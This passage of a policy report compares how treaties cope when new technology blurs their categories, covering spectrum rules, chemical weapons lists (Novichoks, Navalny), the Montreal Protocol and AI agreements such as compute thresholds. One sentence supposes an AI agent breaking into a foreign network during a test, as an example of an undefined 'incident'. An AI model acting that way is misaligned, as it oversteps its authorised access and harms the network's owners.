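Because the radio conferences meet regularly, no government has to persuade the others to reopen the treaty. The conferences wrote rules for moving terminals four times between 2003 and 2023, while the Information Technology Agreement went nineteen years without adding a product. Governments can also trade concessions across many subjects at a conference. The 2027 agenda, for example, has nineteen specific items.

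But a subject that misses one conference's agenda has to wait for the next. The ITU's *Resolution 813 (WRC-23)* (2023), which recommends the 2027 agenda, requires delegates to strictly avoid topics outside the agenda when they use the item for reporting on studies. That closes the obvious route for the EPFD studies. Project DISCO, an industry-side commentary site, expects no general update of the limits until 2031 at the earliest, when they would be 31 years old. A government content with the existing text can therefore gain another four years by keeping a subject off the agenda. The FCC also accuses unnamed participants of "delay tactics" in the technical groups, though it was arguing for acting alone at the time. Meanwhile, the 2027 conference will consider applying limits of the same type to another band, around 17 GHz, in Europe, Africa and Asia.

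Some agreements on chemicals have quicker procedures than the Radio Regulations. The Radio Regulations deal with delays by letting new uses start under No. 4.4 and letting governments relax some limits at home. No. 4.4 falls between the ABM Treaty's default ban on new systems and New START's default freedom, because a company can start at once but risks having to stop. This works best where interference is local and a station can switch off. It would be much less suitable for a weapon or a one-time release of a dangerous technology.

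Countries that act early also gain more influence. By the time delegates meet in Shanghai in October and November 2027, companies will have been selling phone-to-satellite services for years. One speaker at an industry event, quoted by Convergencia Research, said the service "is being commercialized, regulated and implemented before the conference". The FCC hopes that its new EPFD rules will serve as a reference for the ITU. Governments with large satellite companies can set such precedents, which other countries mostly learn of afterwards.

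National rules may also never converge. For decades the FCC has allowed geostationary satellites two degrees apart over the United States, while international rules have presumed six or more. Satellite companies could work with both standards because each satellite served a known region. A low-orbit satellite passes over most of the world's countries every day, so a company has to change the satellite's settings each time it crosses a border.

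## Two agreements that took in new substances

Chemists can make a new poison or refrigerant much faster than governments can negotiate, so a treaty that only names substances will soon have gaps. Two treaties have coped with this better than most. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, defines chemical weapons by the purpose a chemical is held for, and uses lists only to decide what inspectors should check. The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which protects the ozone layer, relies on lists but lets governments quickly tighten the limits on a listed substance. The members of each treaty also meet every year, much more often than the radio conferences are held.

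### A ban by purpose, with lists for inspectors

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a chemical is toxic if its action on life processes can kill people or animals, incapacitate them temporarily or harm them permanently. Every toxic chemical counts as a weapon "except where intended for purposes not prohibited under this Convention", and the exception applies only if the chemical's type and quantity fit the permitted purpose. Permitted purposes include industry, farming, medicine and law enforcement. Lawyers call this rule the general-purpose criterion. Chlorine, for example, is on none of the convention's lists and is lawful at a waterworks, but it becomes a chemical weapon when an army drops it on a town.

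The convention also has three lists of chemicals, called schedules, because inspectors cannot check every factory that handles something poisonous. Schedule 1 contains chemicals with few or no uses except as weapons or weapon ingredients, while Schedules 2 and 3 contain chemicals that industry also uses. A state must declare any facility that makes Schedule 1 chemicals, report the facility's plans every year and admit inspectors. Laboratories that make less than 100 grams a year in total for research or medicine are exempt.

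The Novichok nerve agents show why the lists and the ban are separate. Soviet chemists began developing them in the 1970s. *Updating the CWC* (Costanzi and Koblentz, 2020) explains that Western governments knew about them by the 1990s but did not try to list them, because they feared exposing their intelligence sources and drawing attention to a new kind of weapon. In March 2018 someone poisoned Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy, and his daughter with a Novichok in Salisbury, England. That summer a local woman, Dawn Sturgess, died after spraying her wrists with the same agent from a discarded perfume bottle.

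Britain accused Russia, which denied any involvement. Russia could not have defended the attack on the grounds that the agent was unlisted, because the general-purpose criterion already made it a weapon. Because Novichoks were unlisted, however, no state had to declare work on them, and scientists advising the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which implements the convention, found very little reliable data on the agents' structure and toxicity.

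### How Novichoks got onto the list

Amending the main text of the Chemical Weapons Convention requires a majority of all members to vote in favour with none against, and every state that voted in favour must then ratify the change. Article XV provides a simpler procedure for technical changes to the annexes, which include the schedules. The OPCW's Executive Council, a smaller body of member states, recommends whether to accept a proposal, and its recommendation stands unless a member objects within 90 days. If one does, the next annual conference decides, by a two-thirds majority if it cannot reach consensus. An approved change binds every member without ratification.

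The United States, Canada and the Netherlands submitted a proposal on 16 October 2018, according to OPCW's *Technical Change to Schedule 1(A) of the Annex on Chemicals*.

| Step | Time allowed | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| The OPCW's director-general evaluates the proposal | 60 days from receipt | Evaluation on 14 December 2018 |
| The Executive Council makes a recommendation | 90 days from receipt | Recommended adoption on 14 January 2019 |
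| Members may object | 90 days from receiving the recommendation | Russia objected on 9 April 2019 |
| The conference decides | At its next session | Approved on 27 November 2019 |
| The change takes effect | 180 days after formal notice | In force on 7 June 2020 |

Without Russia's objection, the change would have taken effect in about October 2019, about eight months earlier than it did. Russia could not block the change alone, whereas a single member of the Missile Technology Control Regime can block one.

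Russia had also made a rival proposal with five parts. The joint proposal defined two families of molecules in which four positions could each hold a carbon chain of up to ten atoms. Kelle (2022), in *Adding Novichok Nerve Agents to the CWC Annex on Chemicals*, calculated how many molecules this allows. Two of the positions can each hold hydrogen or one of 879 chains, and there are 386,760 ways to fill the other two, which share a nitrogen atom. The total is 880 × 880 × 386,760, or about 300 billion molecules, before counting ring-shaped groups. Russia's versions of the same two families covered seven molecules.

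A narrow entry is precise, but a chemist can evade it by making a variant it doesn't cover. A broad entry includes variants that nobody has made yet. Critics were probably right to object that some of these may not be very poisonous, but a broad entry does little harm when, as the OPCW's scientific advisers found, nobody has a commercial use for any of these chemicals.

The Executive Council turned down the Russian package because its members could not agree on the fifth part, which the OPCW's staff thought did not meet the criteria for Schedule 1. Russia dropped that part in September 2019, and the conference then approved both proposals by consensus. One of the Russian entries covers carbamates, another class of nerve agent, which the United States had researched during the Cold War but never made into weapons. Each side's proposal therefore added agents that the other had researched. The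 OPCW's *Guidance for States Parties on Article VI Declaration Obligations and Inspections* (2020) set out what members then had to declare.

The new list proved incomplete within weeks. In August 2020 someone poisoned the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny with a nerve agent that was on no schedule but combined features of two of the new entries. Costanzi and Koblentz had warned that April that one of these entries named only a single compound. They had recommended adding the rest of its family and a related family that was also missing.

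The general-purpose criterion covered the new agent anyway, but it did not force anyone to answer for the poisoning. In October 2021 Britain and 44 other governments formally asked Russia to clarify four points, and Russia replied with a long set of documents that did not address them. Any member can demand a challenge inspection of another, but when Kelle wrote, none had done so over the poisoning. He concluded that no list will ever be complete and that members should reaffirm the general-purpose criterion.

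### Sprayed drugs and a frog toxin

When an agreement defines what it covers by purpose, a government can relabel the purpose. Agreements on AI that used such definitions would have the same weakness. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows toxic chemicals for law enforcement, including riot control. Police can use tear gas on this basis because it irritates the senses only briefly.

In October 2002 Russian special forces released an aerosol of drugs that act on the central nervous system to end a siege at a Moscow theatre. They freed hostages, but 125 people died from the drugs, according to the Arms Control Association's *Arias Appointed for Second Term at OPCW*. Such aerosols are dangerous because they spread unevenly and people react differently to the drugs, so an amount that only puts one person to sleep may kill another.

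The members took nineteen years to respond. In December 2021 they decided that aerosol use of these drugs "is understood to be inconsistent with law enforcement purposes" (OPCW, *Understanding Regarding the Aerosolised Use of Central Nervous System-Acting Chemicals*, 2021). The proposal had 52 sponsors (OPCW, 2021). Eighty-five states voted in favour, ten voted against, including Russia and China, and 33 abstained.

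Article VIII lets the conference decide matters of substance by two-thirds of the votes cast, and this decision received 85 of 95, or 89%. Russia's envoy was therefore wrong to argue that the OPCW can decide only by consensus, the basis for the envoy's claim that the decision had no legal or practical meaning, as the Russian state agency TASS reported. The decision covers only spraying by police and similar forces, and expressly leaves other permitted uses alone. The envoy complained that it did not specify which of about 10,000 substances, many of them used in farming and medicine, it was meant to ban (TASS), but a list of named drugs would have been easy to evade, as the Novichok list was.

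A better objection is that a later interpretation of a treaty counts under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties when the parties agree on it. Ten members voted against this one, so Russia could still claim that the law-enforcement exception covers what it did in 2002.

The Navalny case later involved an overlap between two treaties. Navalny died in a Russian prison in February 2024. Two years later, five European governments announced in *Joint statement by The UK, Sweden, France, Germany, and The Netherlands* (2026), published by the Swedish government, that their laboratories had found epibatidine, a toxin from South American frogs, in samples from his body. Russia rejected the accusation and argued that the OPCW may not discuss toxins because they belong under the Biological and Toxin Weapons Convention, according to Meduza's *Russia formally rejects Navalny poisoning allegations*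 (2026).

This argument would matter a lot if it succeeded, because the biological treaty has no inspectors. A state can complain to the UN Security Council, but Russia has a veto there. Barry de Vries, writing in the Lieber Institute's *The Alleged Poisoning of Alexei Navalny* (2026), answers that a toxin is also a toxic chemical, so both treaties apply. Schedule 1 of the chemical treaty supports this view, since it has listed two toxins, ricin and saxitoxin, from the start. In July 2026 the EU sanctioned six Russian scientists for helping to develop chemical weapons, epibatidine in particular, according to B.T.'s *EU sanktionerer personer for udvikling af gift fundet i Navalnyjs krop* (2026).

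### Adjustments and amendments to the Montreal Protocol

The Montreal Protocol limits only the substances listed in its annexes and has no general-purpose criterion. At first, these substances were five chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), used in refrigerators and spray cans, and three halons, used in fire extinguishers. The protocol's parties can change the limits in two ways.

An adjustment changes the timetable for a substance that the annexes already list. The parties try to reach consensus, but as a last resort they can adopt one by a two-thirds majority that includes majorities of both developed and developing countries. It normally takes effect six months after formal notice and binds every party, including any that voted against it. The parties have always reached consensus so far, though the possibility of a vote presumably weakens any party that wants to hold out. The 1987 text required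 developed countries only to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the century. Adjustments in 1990 and 1992 changed this to a complete phase-out, first by 2000 and then by 1996, without any new ratification.

An amendment can add a substance, but it binds only the states that ratify it. In 1992 the parties used one to add hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs), which companies were adopting as replacements for CFCs because they do less damage to ozone. It took until the mid-2010s for every party to ratify the amendments of the 1990s. But once a substance is listed, its limits can change quickly. An adjustment in 2007 brought the main phase-out dates for HCFCs forward by ten years, to 2020 for developed countries and 2030 for developing ones.

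### HFCs and the Kigali Amendment

The protocol weights each substance by its ozone-depleting potential, the damage a kilogram does compared with a kilogram of a standard CFC. Hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs) have a potential of zero because they contain no chlorine or bromine, the elements that destroy ozone, but many are strong greenhouse gases. Global warming potential compares a gas's warming effect over 100 years with that of the same mass of carbon dioxide.

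| 100 tonnes of | Ozone-depleting potential | Weighted tonnes under the original rules | Global warming potential | Equivalent in tonnes of carbon dioxide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CFC-12 | 1 | 100 | 10,900 | 1,090,000 |
| HCFC-22 | 0.055 | 5.5 | 1,810 | 181,000 |
| HFC-134a | 0 | 0 | 1,430 | 143,000 |

Replacing CFC-12 with HFC-134a therefore helped the climate as well as the ozone layer. But HFC use was growing, because demand for air conditioning was rising fast and the Montreal Protocol did not limit HFCs. The treaty's fund for developing countries had even helped factories switch to them. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 covered HFCs, but only within overall limits on greenhouse gases, and only for developed countries.

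In 2009 Micronesia and Mauritius proposed bringing HFCs into the Montreal Protocol, and the United States, Canada and Mexico soon followed with a similar proposal. India, China and several Gulf states resisted for years, arguing that HFCs do not harm ozone and so belonged in the climate negotiations. Their reading matched the existing text, but supporters replied that the phase-out of CFCs had created the market for HFCs, which made HFCs the ozone treaty's responsibility.

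The parties could not use an adjustment, because HFCs were not on any list. An amendment avoided the argument over the old text because it could change what the treaty covered. American regulators had instead read an existing law broadly, using their power over substitutes for ozone-depleting substances to restrict HFCs. In Mexichem Fluor v. EPA (2017), a federal appeals court ruled that they could not use that power to make companies replace HFCs, because HFCs do not deplete ozone. Congress passed a separate law on HFCs in 2020.

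The parties adopted the Kigali Amendment in October 2016. It lists 18 HFCs and limits them by global warming potential. Most developed countries must cut their use 85% by 2036, China and most developing countries 80% by 2045, and India and some other hot countries 85% by 2047. The amendment took effect in 2019, and more than 160 parties have joined it. The UN-backed scientific assessment of 2022 estimated that the amendment would avoid 0.3 to 0.5 °C of warming by 2100.

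The list is closed, so the same problem could recur. Many companies are now adopting hydrofluoroolefins, which the protocol does not limit. These chemicals break down in the air within days and cause little warming, but some leave behind trifluoroacetic acid, which persists in water.

### Why the two treaties coped

Procedure may matter less than the circumstances in which governments used it, but the number of producers alone does not seem to explain the outcomes. The ozone treaty's success is often attributed to the small number of companies that made CFCs. DuPont alone made about a quarter of the world's supply, so regulators had few firms to persuade or watch. However, few companies make large armed drones either, and the members of the missile regime still could not agree. By 2016 there were many HFC producers, with China the largest, yet the parties to the ozone treaty reached a deal.

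The availability of substitutes is a stronger explanation. DuPont shelved its research on alternatives in the early 1980s, when regulation seemed unlikely, and resumed it when limits looked likely again, so the prospect of a treaty helped produce the substitutes. Methyl bromide, a pesticide the parties added in 1992, is a useful comparison because the treaty and its procedures were the same. Developed countries were supposed to stop using it in 2005, but American strawberry growers had no equally good replacement, and the United States obtained exemptions for them for about another decade.

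The Montreal Protocol also bans trade in the listed substances with states that have not joined, which gave countries a strong reason to join early. Trade bans cannot fully explain why countries joined the Kigali Amendment, whose ban on HFC trade with non-members starts only in 2033, though exporters may be planning ahead. The fund for developing countries probably mattered at least as much, because it paid much of their cost of switching to substitutes.

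Political will is harder to test, because people tend to infer it from success. In 2019, governments agreed by consensus to list the Novichok agents, even while accusing one another of using chemical weapons. The listing required them to give up little, since nobody sold Novichoks and Russia denied ever having made them. Two years later, the same conference could not reach consensus on sprayed drugs, which Russian forces had used, and had to vote. Governments' willingness to update the rules seems to have depended on what each would have to give up.

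Relations have since worsened. According to Ukrainian National News, Russia failed in November 2026 to win a seat on the OPCW's Executive Council for the fourth time in a row, losing to Poland and Estonia. A consensus like the one in 2019 now looks less likely, but members could still add a chemical by a two-thirds vote.

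## What the eight cases share and where they differ

Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention closed a gap in about two years, while the United States and Antigua have been arguing over one category for more than twenty. The table has twelve rows because four of the eight cases contained two separate disputes. The last column counts time from the event that started each dispute, so it leaves out earlier delays, such as the years when Western governments knew about Novichoks but did not try to list them.

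| Dispute | What the category rested on | Failure | Who made the change | Who lost | Remedy | Time to repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tribal gaming: electronic bingo | Players competing with one another | Overlap, then drift | Manufacturers | States | New federal rules, proposed and withdrawn | Not repaired |
| Tribal gaming: New York racetracks | The name of the machine and the venue | Overlap | Racetracks | Seneca Nation | Withholding payments | About 5 years, in part |
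| Sports event contracts | The definition of a swap | Overlap | Kalshi, with the CFTC's support | Tribes and states | Lawsuits | Open since 2025 |
| Online betting | An entry in a list of services | Overlap | WTO judges, after Antigua complained | The United States on paper, Antigua in practice | Retaliation of up to $21 million a year | Open since 2003 |
| Electronics tariffs | Customs codes and descriptions | Overlap | The EU | American, Japanese and Taiwanese exporters | WTO ruling | About 5 years |
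| Missile defence: lasers | What a system does | Disputed gap | The United States | The Soviet Union, potentially | Pressure from the US Senate | 8 years |
| New START: Russia's new weapons | Ballistic missiles and bombers | Gap | Russia | The United States | Talks | Not repaired |
| Armed drones | Payload and range | Drift | Manufacturers, then the United States | Members that wanted restraint | None | No joint repair since 2017 |
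| Spectrum: dishes that move | Whether a station moves | Overlap | Manufacturers | Existing users of the bands | Regular conferences | 20 years, band by band |
| Spectrum: low-orbit satellites | Signal power at a dish | Drift | Satellite companies | Low-orbit operators | National opt-out | 2026 in the United States, 2031 or later elsewhere |
| Chemicals: Novichoks | Named substances | Gap in the inspection lists | Soviet chemists | Members relying on inspections | Two-thirds vote | About 2 years |
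| Chemicals: HFCs | Named substances | Gap | Chemical companies | Countries worried about the climate | Amendment | 10 years |

### Who chooses the label

When one thing fits two categories, whoever chooses the label usually benefits from it until a court or conference decides otherwise. Kalshi certified its own sports contracts and sold them for nineteen months before an appeals court rejected the label. The EU charged duty on some computer monitors for about five years before a WTO panel ruled against it. WTO remedies apply only to the future, so the exporting countries got no compensation for those years.

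There are exceptions. The New York racetracks chose the word "casino" for themselves, which helped the Senecas argue that they could stop paying the state. In Antigua's case, judges worked out the label from documents written in the early 1990s, so neither government chose it. The radio conferences wrote conditions for dishes in motion without deciding whether the dishes were fixed or mobile.

In half of the cases, private companies made the change without any government first redefining a term. These companies had made no promise, so the losing government or tribe usually had to complain that another government had allowed the change. Tribes cannot make that complaint about the states that are fighting Kalshi.

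### What the parties may do while they talk

A duty to consult had little effect unless a rule settled what each side could do during the talks, as a comparison of the ABM Treaty and New START shows. The effect of even a strict default depends on who applies it. Federal judges applied one to Kalshi, while under the missile export guidelines each government applied the presumption of denial to its own exports.

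Talks also did better when they could end in a vote. Russia's objection only delayed the listing of Novichoks, but the drone talks needed unanimity and failed.

### The power to withhold something

The Senecas and the Seminoles reached settlements after they stopped paying their states or kept the right to stop. Antigua won its case but had little to withhold, and it has no settlement. Bown (2004) found a similar pattern in trade disputes that governments began and finished between 1973 and 1998. He found substantial evidence that power, including the complainant's ability to threaten retaliation, influenced whether accused governments opened their markets as promised. He found only limited evidence that particular procedures helped, beyond the existence of a forum for disputes. Most of his data predate the WTO, which opened in 1995 with stricter procedures, so the study may understate what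 procedure can do, although Antigua used those stricter procedures and still got little.

Withholding does not affect a company such as Kalshi, and a court may order payment, as the Senecas later found. It is also not always necessary. The parties to the ozone treaty added HFCs without it.

### Why agreements leave things out

Economists call a contract incomplete if it does not specify what the parties must do in every situation that could arise. In a research summary for the US National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER 2011), Giovanni Maggi describes a model he built with Henrik Horn and Robert Staiger, in which trade agreements are incomplete because writing terms is costly.

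A well-drafted agreement can still have a gap. Suppose a clause on a possible future product would cost two governments $1 million to negotiate. It would be worth $50 million to them if the product appeared, but they think the chance of that is only 1 in 100. The expected value of the clause is 0.01 × $50 million, or $0.5 million, so they sensibly leave it out. If the product does appear, they lack a clause worth $50 million.

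The model distinguishes rigidity from discretion. A rigid rule stays the same when circumstances change, which causes drift. For example, the 500 kg payload limit stayed in place while drones grew. With discretion, the agreement leaves a matter to each government, much as New START left nuclear-powered torpedoes to Russia. Overlap fits the theory less well, because the agreement addresses the product but in two different ways. The theory also assumes that negotiators know what they are leaving out, but the United States said it had opened its betting market by mistake.

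Maggi adds that most WTO disputes concern vague provisions or matters the text doesn't address, and that one role of the WTO's court may be to "complete" the agreement. The WTO's judges did this for online betting and office machines. No court could do so for New START or the drone guidelines, and in both cases each government kept its own interpretation.

### Compensation without a breach

Trade law has a remedy that seems designed for reclassification. Under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the WTO's treaty on goods, a government can bring a "non-violation complaint" against a measure that breaks no rule but takes away a benefit the government expected from a negotiated concession. A tribe with a similar right could claim compensation for lost revenue without proving that the state broke the compact.

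The non-violation remedy dates from before the GATT. Jamieson Greer, the US Trade Representative, said in a February 2026 speech that the drafters had not tried to list every policy that could reduce the value of a concession. *Jamieson Greer on the Non-Violation Remedy* (2026), a post on a trade law blog, argues that they did try. At a League of Nations conference in London in 1933, officials listed disguised forms of protection, but they doubted that any list could be complete, so they added a general clause, much as the drafters of the Chemical Weapons Convention did. The listed items became the basis for most later trade law, while the general clause proved hard to use.

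A non-violation complaint is hard to use mainly because of the test that complainants must meet. According to CSIS's *Straight to Rebalancing?* (2023), a complainant must show that it could not reasonably have anticipated the measure when it negotiated the concession. In 1996 the United States argued that Japan's regulation of its film market had cancelled out the benefit of lower tariffs for American film companies, and lost. No non-violation complaint had succeeded at the WTO as of the 2023 paper. The Senecas would probably fail the same test, because New York had authorised video lottery terminals at racetracks before they signed their compact.

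Even a government that wins its case gets less than it would for a breach. The other government need not withdraw the measure and owes only a "mutually satisfactory adjustment", and lawyers disagree about whether the winner may retaliate if none follows. DeRemer, an economist, describes this as a liability rule, under which a government may act as it likes if it compensates those it harms. He argues that governments choose such rules when a strict ban would be a heavy burden relative to the gains from cooperating. Under the Seneca compact, New York could similarly license competitors if it was willing to lose the tribe's payments.

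A non-violation complaint also has to concern a government action. When a company redesigns its product, as the bingo manufacturers did, the government that loses out has no measure to complain about. The GATT has a broader clause on "any other situation", which can apply without any specific government action (GATT, 1989). That clause would fit technological change well, but CSIS reports that no government has tried it at the WTO.

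The clause may be useful even though few complaints succeed. Staiger and Sykes (2013), in *Non-Violations*, found that governments seldom bring these complaints, usually drop or settle them before a ruling, and often lose the ones that judges decide. In a later model, Staiger and Sykes (2017), in *How Important Can the Non-violation Clause Be for the GATT/WTO?*, showed that the clause could still deter governments from adopting measures that would provoke a complaint. Such deterrence is possible but hard to check, since a measure that was never adopted leaves little trace.

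### Evidence from larger sets of agreements

This report includes each of the eight cases because reclassification caused a visible dispute, so they cannot show how often reclassification does harm. They probably make harm look more common than it is, because governments that settle a classification quietly, as they did with multimedia computers in 1998, attract little attention. The United States or one of its states is also a party in every case, which may exaggerate how often a government can rewrite a rule for itself.

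In *The Continent of International Law*, Barbara Koremenos (2016) studied a random sample of agreements registered with the United Nations, covering economics, the environment, human rights and security. Most have an end date, including over 80% of the economic agreements and just over half of the environmental ones. In the chapter *Escape clauses and withdrawal clauses*, she reports that 70% of agreements let a party withdraw and 19% have an escape clause. Only 13 agreements, about 6%, have no end date and neither type of clause. In the paper *Contracting around International Uncertainty*, Koremenos (2005) found that states use end dates more when they are less certain about the future.

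Most of the agreements in the table are unusual in having no end date, since only New START and the gaming compacts had one. New technology has more time to affect agreements without an end date, which is another reason to expect these cases to be worse than average. An end date gives the losing side a chance to renegotiate, but it also lets the other side leave without breaching the agreement, so the parties risk having no agreement instead of one with an outdated category.

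In *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI*, Wan, Tefera and colleagues (2026) sorted 128 arms control agreements from 1817 to 2021 by the oversight they provide, and found that nearly 40% have none. An outside body can verify compliance under the strongest agreements, while under weaker ones the parties report on themselves or merely consult. Governments made 17 agreements with independent verification in the 1990s and none in the 2000s. The study came out of a two-day research event at Uppsala University. It counts every agreement equally, so readers can learn little from it about how much each one mattered.

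A lack of inspectors is also a smaller problem for reclassification than for cheating, because in most of the twelve disputes everyone knew the facts. American officials knew what Poseidon was, and customs officers could see the sockets on a monitor. The parties needed someone who could decide what to call these things, but only about half of the agreements in Koremenos's sample include a procedure for resolving disputes. Inspections also do not ensure that an agreement lasts. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles and New START both had them, and both have ended.

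### Whether technology is only the excuse

A sceptic could say that governments keep agreements that suit them and drop the rest, and that a new technology is only an excuse. *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (Scharre and Lamberth, 2022) offers support for this view. It compares attempts to limit weapons from ancient times to the ban on cluster munitions, and concludes that a weapon's military value matters most to whether states want limits. An agreement's legal status seemed to have "little to no bearing" on its success, because states comply mainly out of fear that an enemy will respond in kind. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which limited the size of warships and their guns, also fits this view. By Finke's account, several parties broke it in spirit or outright before Japan gave notice to end it.

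Of the eight cases, the strategic arms case supports the objection best. The United States left the ABM Treaty to build interceptors that the treaty had plainly covered since 1972, and New START expired during the war in Ukraine. The drone case supports the objection in part. The United States wanted sales that the old rule discouraged, but only because drones had become useful enough for many governments to buy.

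The objection that interests had changed fails for most of the other cases. New York still wanted the Senecas' money and the Senecas still wanted exclusivity when the racetracks changed their names. The states and tribes now fighting Kalshi both want their compacts to work. The EU stayed in the electronics agreement after losing the dispute and later joined its expansion. In Antigua's case, the United States had opposed foreign bookmakers all along, and it moved to withdraw its promise only after judges had interpreted it to cover online betting. Changed interests seem to better explain why agreements end than who gains or loses while they continue.

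The two explanations are also hard to separate, because technology can itself change what governments want. Before the First World War, governments banned the use of projectiles that spread poison gas but not the release of gas from canisters, and Germany used that loophole. A better definition might only have made Germany break the rule openly, as countries on both sides later did. According to Scharre and Lamberth, limits on bombing cities failed instead because the delegates who wrote them in 1899 had not foreseen how hard it would be to defend against aircraft, and governments no longer wanted the restraint once bombing proved useful.

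## The categories that AI agreements rest on

Governments have started to make agreements about AI, mostly in general terms. In 2026 the United States and China agreed to discuss AI and to set up a channel for reporting incidents. American officials say the two presidents also agreed to keep people involved in military decisions. Europe has a treaty and an EU law with more detailed definitions. Researchers have proposed stricter agreements that would depend on measurable categories, such as a model's training compute or a chip's performance. Companies have already designed products around one of these measures.

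### What the United States and China agreed in 2026

After Xi Jinping visited Washington from 23 to 25 September, each government published its own list of results. The American list, The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents", as quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). The White House also said the two leaders had agreed to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". Trump prefers the new term because he thinks "artificial" makes the intelligence sound "fake".

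The Chinese list, in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), covers the same dialogue and channel but calls them the "AI Dialogue" and a channel for "AI incidents". It does not use the term "super intelligence".

The difference is harmless while Washington uses the new term for all AI, but researchers usually mean something much narrower. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) defines superintelligence as "AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks". A later American government that wanted to hide an embarrassing failure could argue that it did not have to notify China because the system involved was not superintelligent. China could cite its own list in response, but no court could settle the dispute.

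Neither list defines an incident. Berkowitz (2026) notes in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it is unclear which events would justify using the channel or what each side would tell the other. If an American company's AI agent broke into a Chinese network during a test, for example, Washington could treat this as an incident, a crime or a private matter.

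Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump told NBC that they thought it was good to have "at least minimum guardrails" but "didn't get into the definition", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). He also said that day that he would not allow strong regulation meant to control and suppress AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, described an understanding on military AI the next day.

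| Subject | American account | Chinese account | Left undefined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident channel | "SI incidents" | "AI incidents" | Which incidents count, and what notice each side gives |
| Safety rules | Both leaders want "minimum guardrails" | Xi called for AI to stay under human control | What the minimum is |
| Military use | Humans must be involved | Not mentioned in Xinhua's report of the meeting | Which decisions, and what "involved" means |

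Bessent gave several versions of the military promise in one interview. He said humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that the technology makes, then that the technology should not be autonomous for "major military actions", and finally that no major operation should be "launched" without a human. The broadest version would cover a ship's defences firing automatically at an incoming missile. Under the narrowest, a general could order an operation and leave software to choose every target. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, notes that neither side has explained how the understanding will work.

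In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi made a narrower statement that humans must keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. That promise is also hard to verify, but a nuclear launch is a much clearer category than a major military action.

### Two European approaches

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 members, opened its AI convention for signature in September 2024. The United States, Britain and the EU were among the first to sign. The convention defines an AI system as a machine-based system that infers from its inputs how to generate outputs, such as predictions, content, recommendations or decisions, that may influence physical or virtual environments. The definition contains no number that could go out of date, and it would cover almost any future system that learns.

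The convention also does not cover national defence, and its parties need not apply it to activities that protect national security. It leaves out research and development on systems that are not yet available for use, unless testing them could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. So an AI company that let only its own staff use its strongest model could argue that the convention did not yet apply to that model.

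The EU's AI Act of 2024 presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" once its developer has used more than 10²⁵ FLOP (floating-point operations, or single arithmetic steps) to train it. The developer must then tell the European Commission within two weeks, test the model for serious risks, reduce those risks, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents. The developer may argue that its model is an exception. The Commission can also apply the same rules to a model below this threshold, using criteria such as test results and the number of users.

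Article 51 of the act requires the Commission to change the threshold when better algorithms or hardware make this necessary. The Commission does this through a delegated act, which takes effect unless the European Parliament or the Council, which represents the member governments, objects within three months. Either can extend that period by three months. The change doesn't need ratification by national parliaments, and no single government can block it. This is quicker than any procedure in the electronics or missile agreements, but it works only because the member states had already given the EU power to make law.

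### What a fixed compute cap buys after three years

Scher and colleagues propose a much lower threshold for a treaty led by the United States and China. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that warns that AI could cause human extinction. Their treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴, and require neither for smaller runs. The ban would cover repeating the training of some models already public in 2025, such as DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

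The cap would stay the same while developers learned to do more with each operation. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) estimated in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* that the compute needed to reach a given performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, with a range of five to fourteen months. At that rate, the compute needed would halve 36 ÷ 8 = 4.5 times in three years, so a run of 10²⁴ FLOP would then match one that takes about 23 (2⁴·⁵) times as much compute today.

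| Compute needed halves every | Gain over three years | What 10²⁴ FLOP would then match today | Cap that would hold performance steady |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 months | 6 times | 6 × 10²⁴ | 1.7 × 10²³ |
| 8 months | 23 times | 2.3 × 10²⁵ | 4.4 × 10²² |
| 5 months | 147 times | 1.5 × 10²⁶ | 6.8 × 10²¹ |

On the middle estimate, a developer could match DeepSeek-R1 within the cap after about sixteen months, since that takes a fourfold saving in compute, or two halvings. After three years, a training run within the cap would match one that today uses more than twice the compute of the EU's threshold. On the fastest estimate, holding performance steady would require lowering the cap below the level at which Scher and colleagues would start monitoring.

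These figures may overstate the drift under an actual treaty. Gundlach and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, found that much of the past gain came from the switch to the transformer, the design behind today's language models, whose advantage grows with the size of the run. Models trained at a fixed 10²⁴ FLOP might therefore improve more slowly. Scher and colleagues accept that models trained at their limit would become more capable, potentially much more, even before a treaty took effect. Their draft would restrict research into better algorithms as well as training runs. The research restrictions would slow the drift, but compliance with them would be much harder to inspect.

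A fixed threshold can also cover too many models. As companies spend more on training, more models cross the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, including some that are well behind the best. Raising the threshold would exempt those models from the extra duties, but it would also exempt efficient models that are as capable as the ones that worried legislators in 2024.

### Gains that training compute hardly registers

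Ho and colleagues measured how well models predict text. Since their data ended, developers have come to rely on methods that improve models in other ways, often with little extra training compute.

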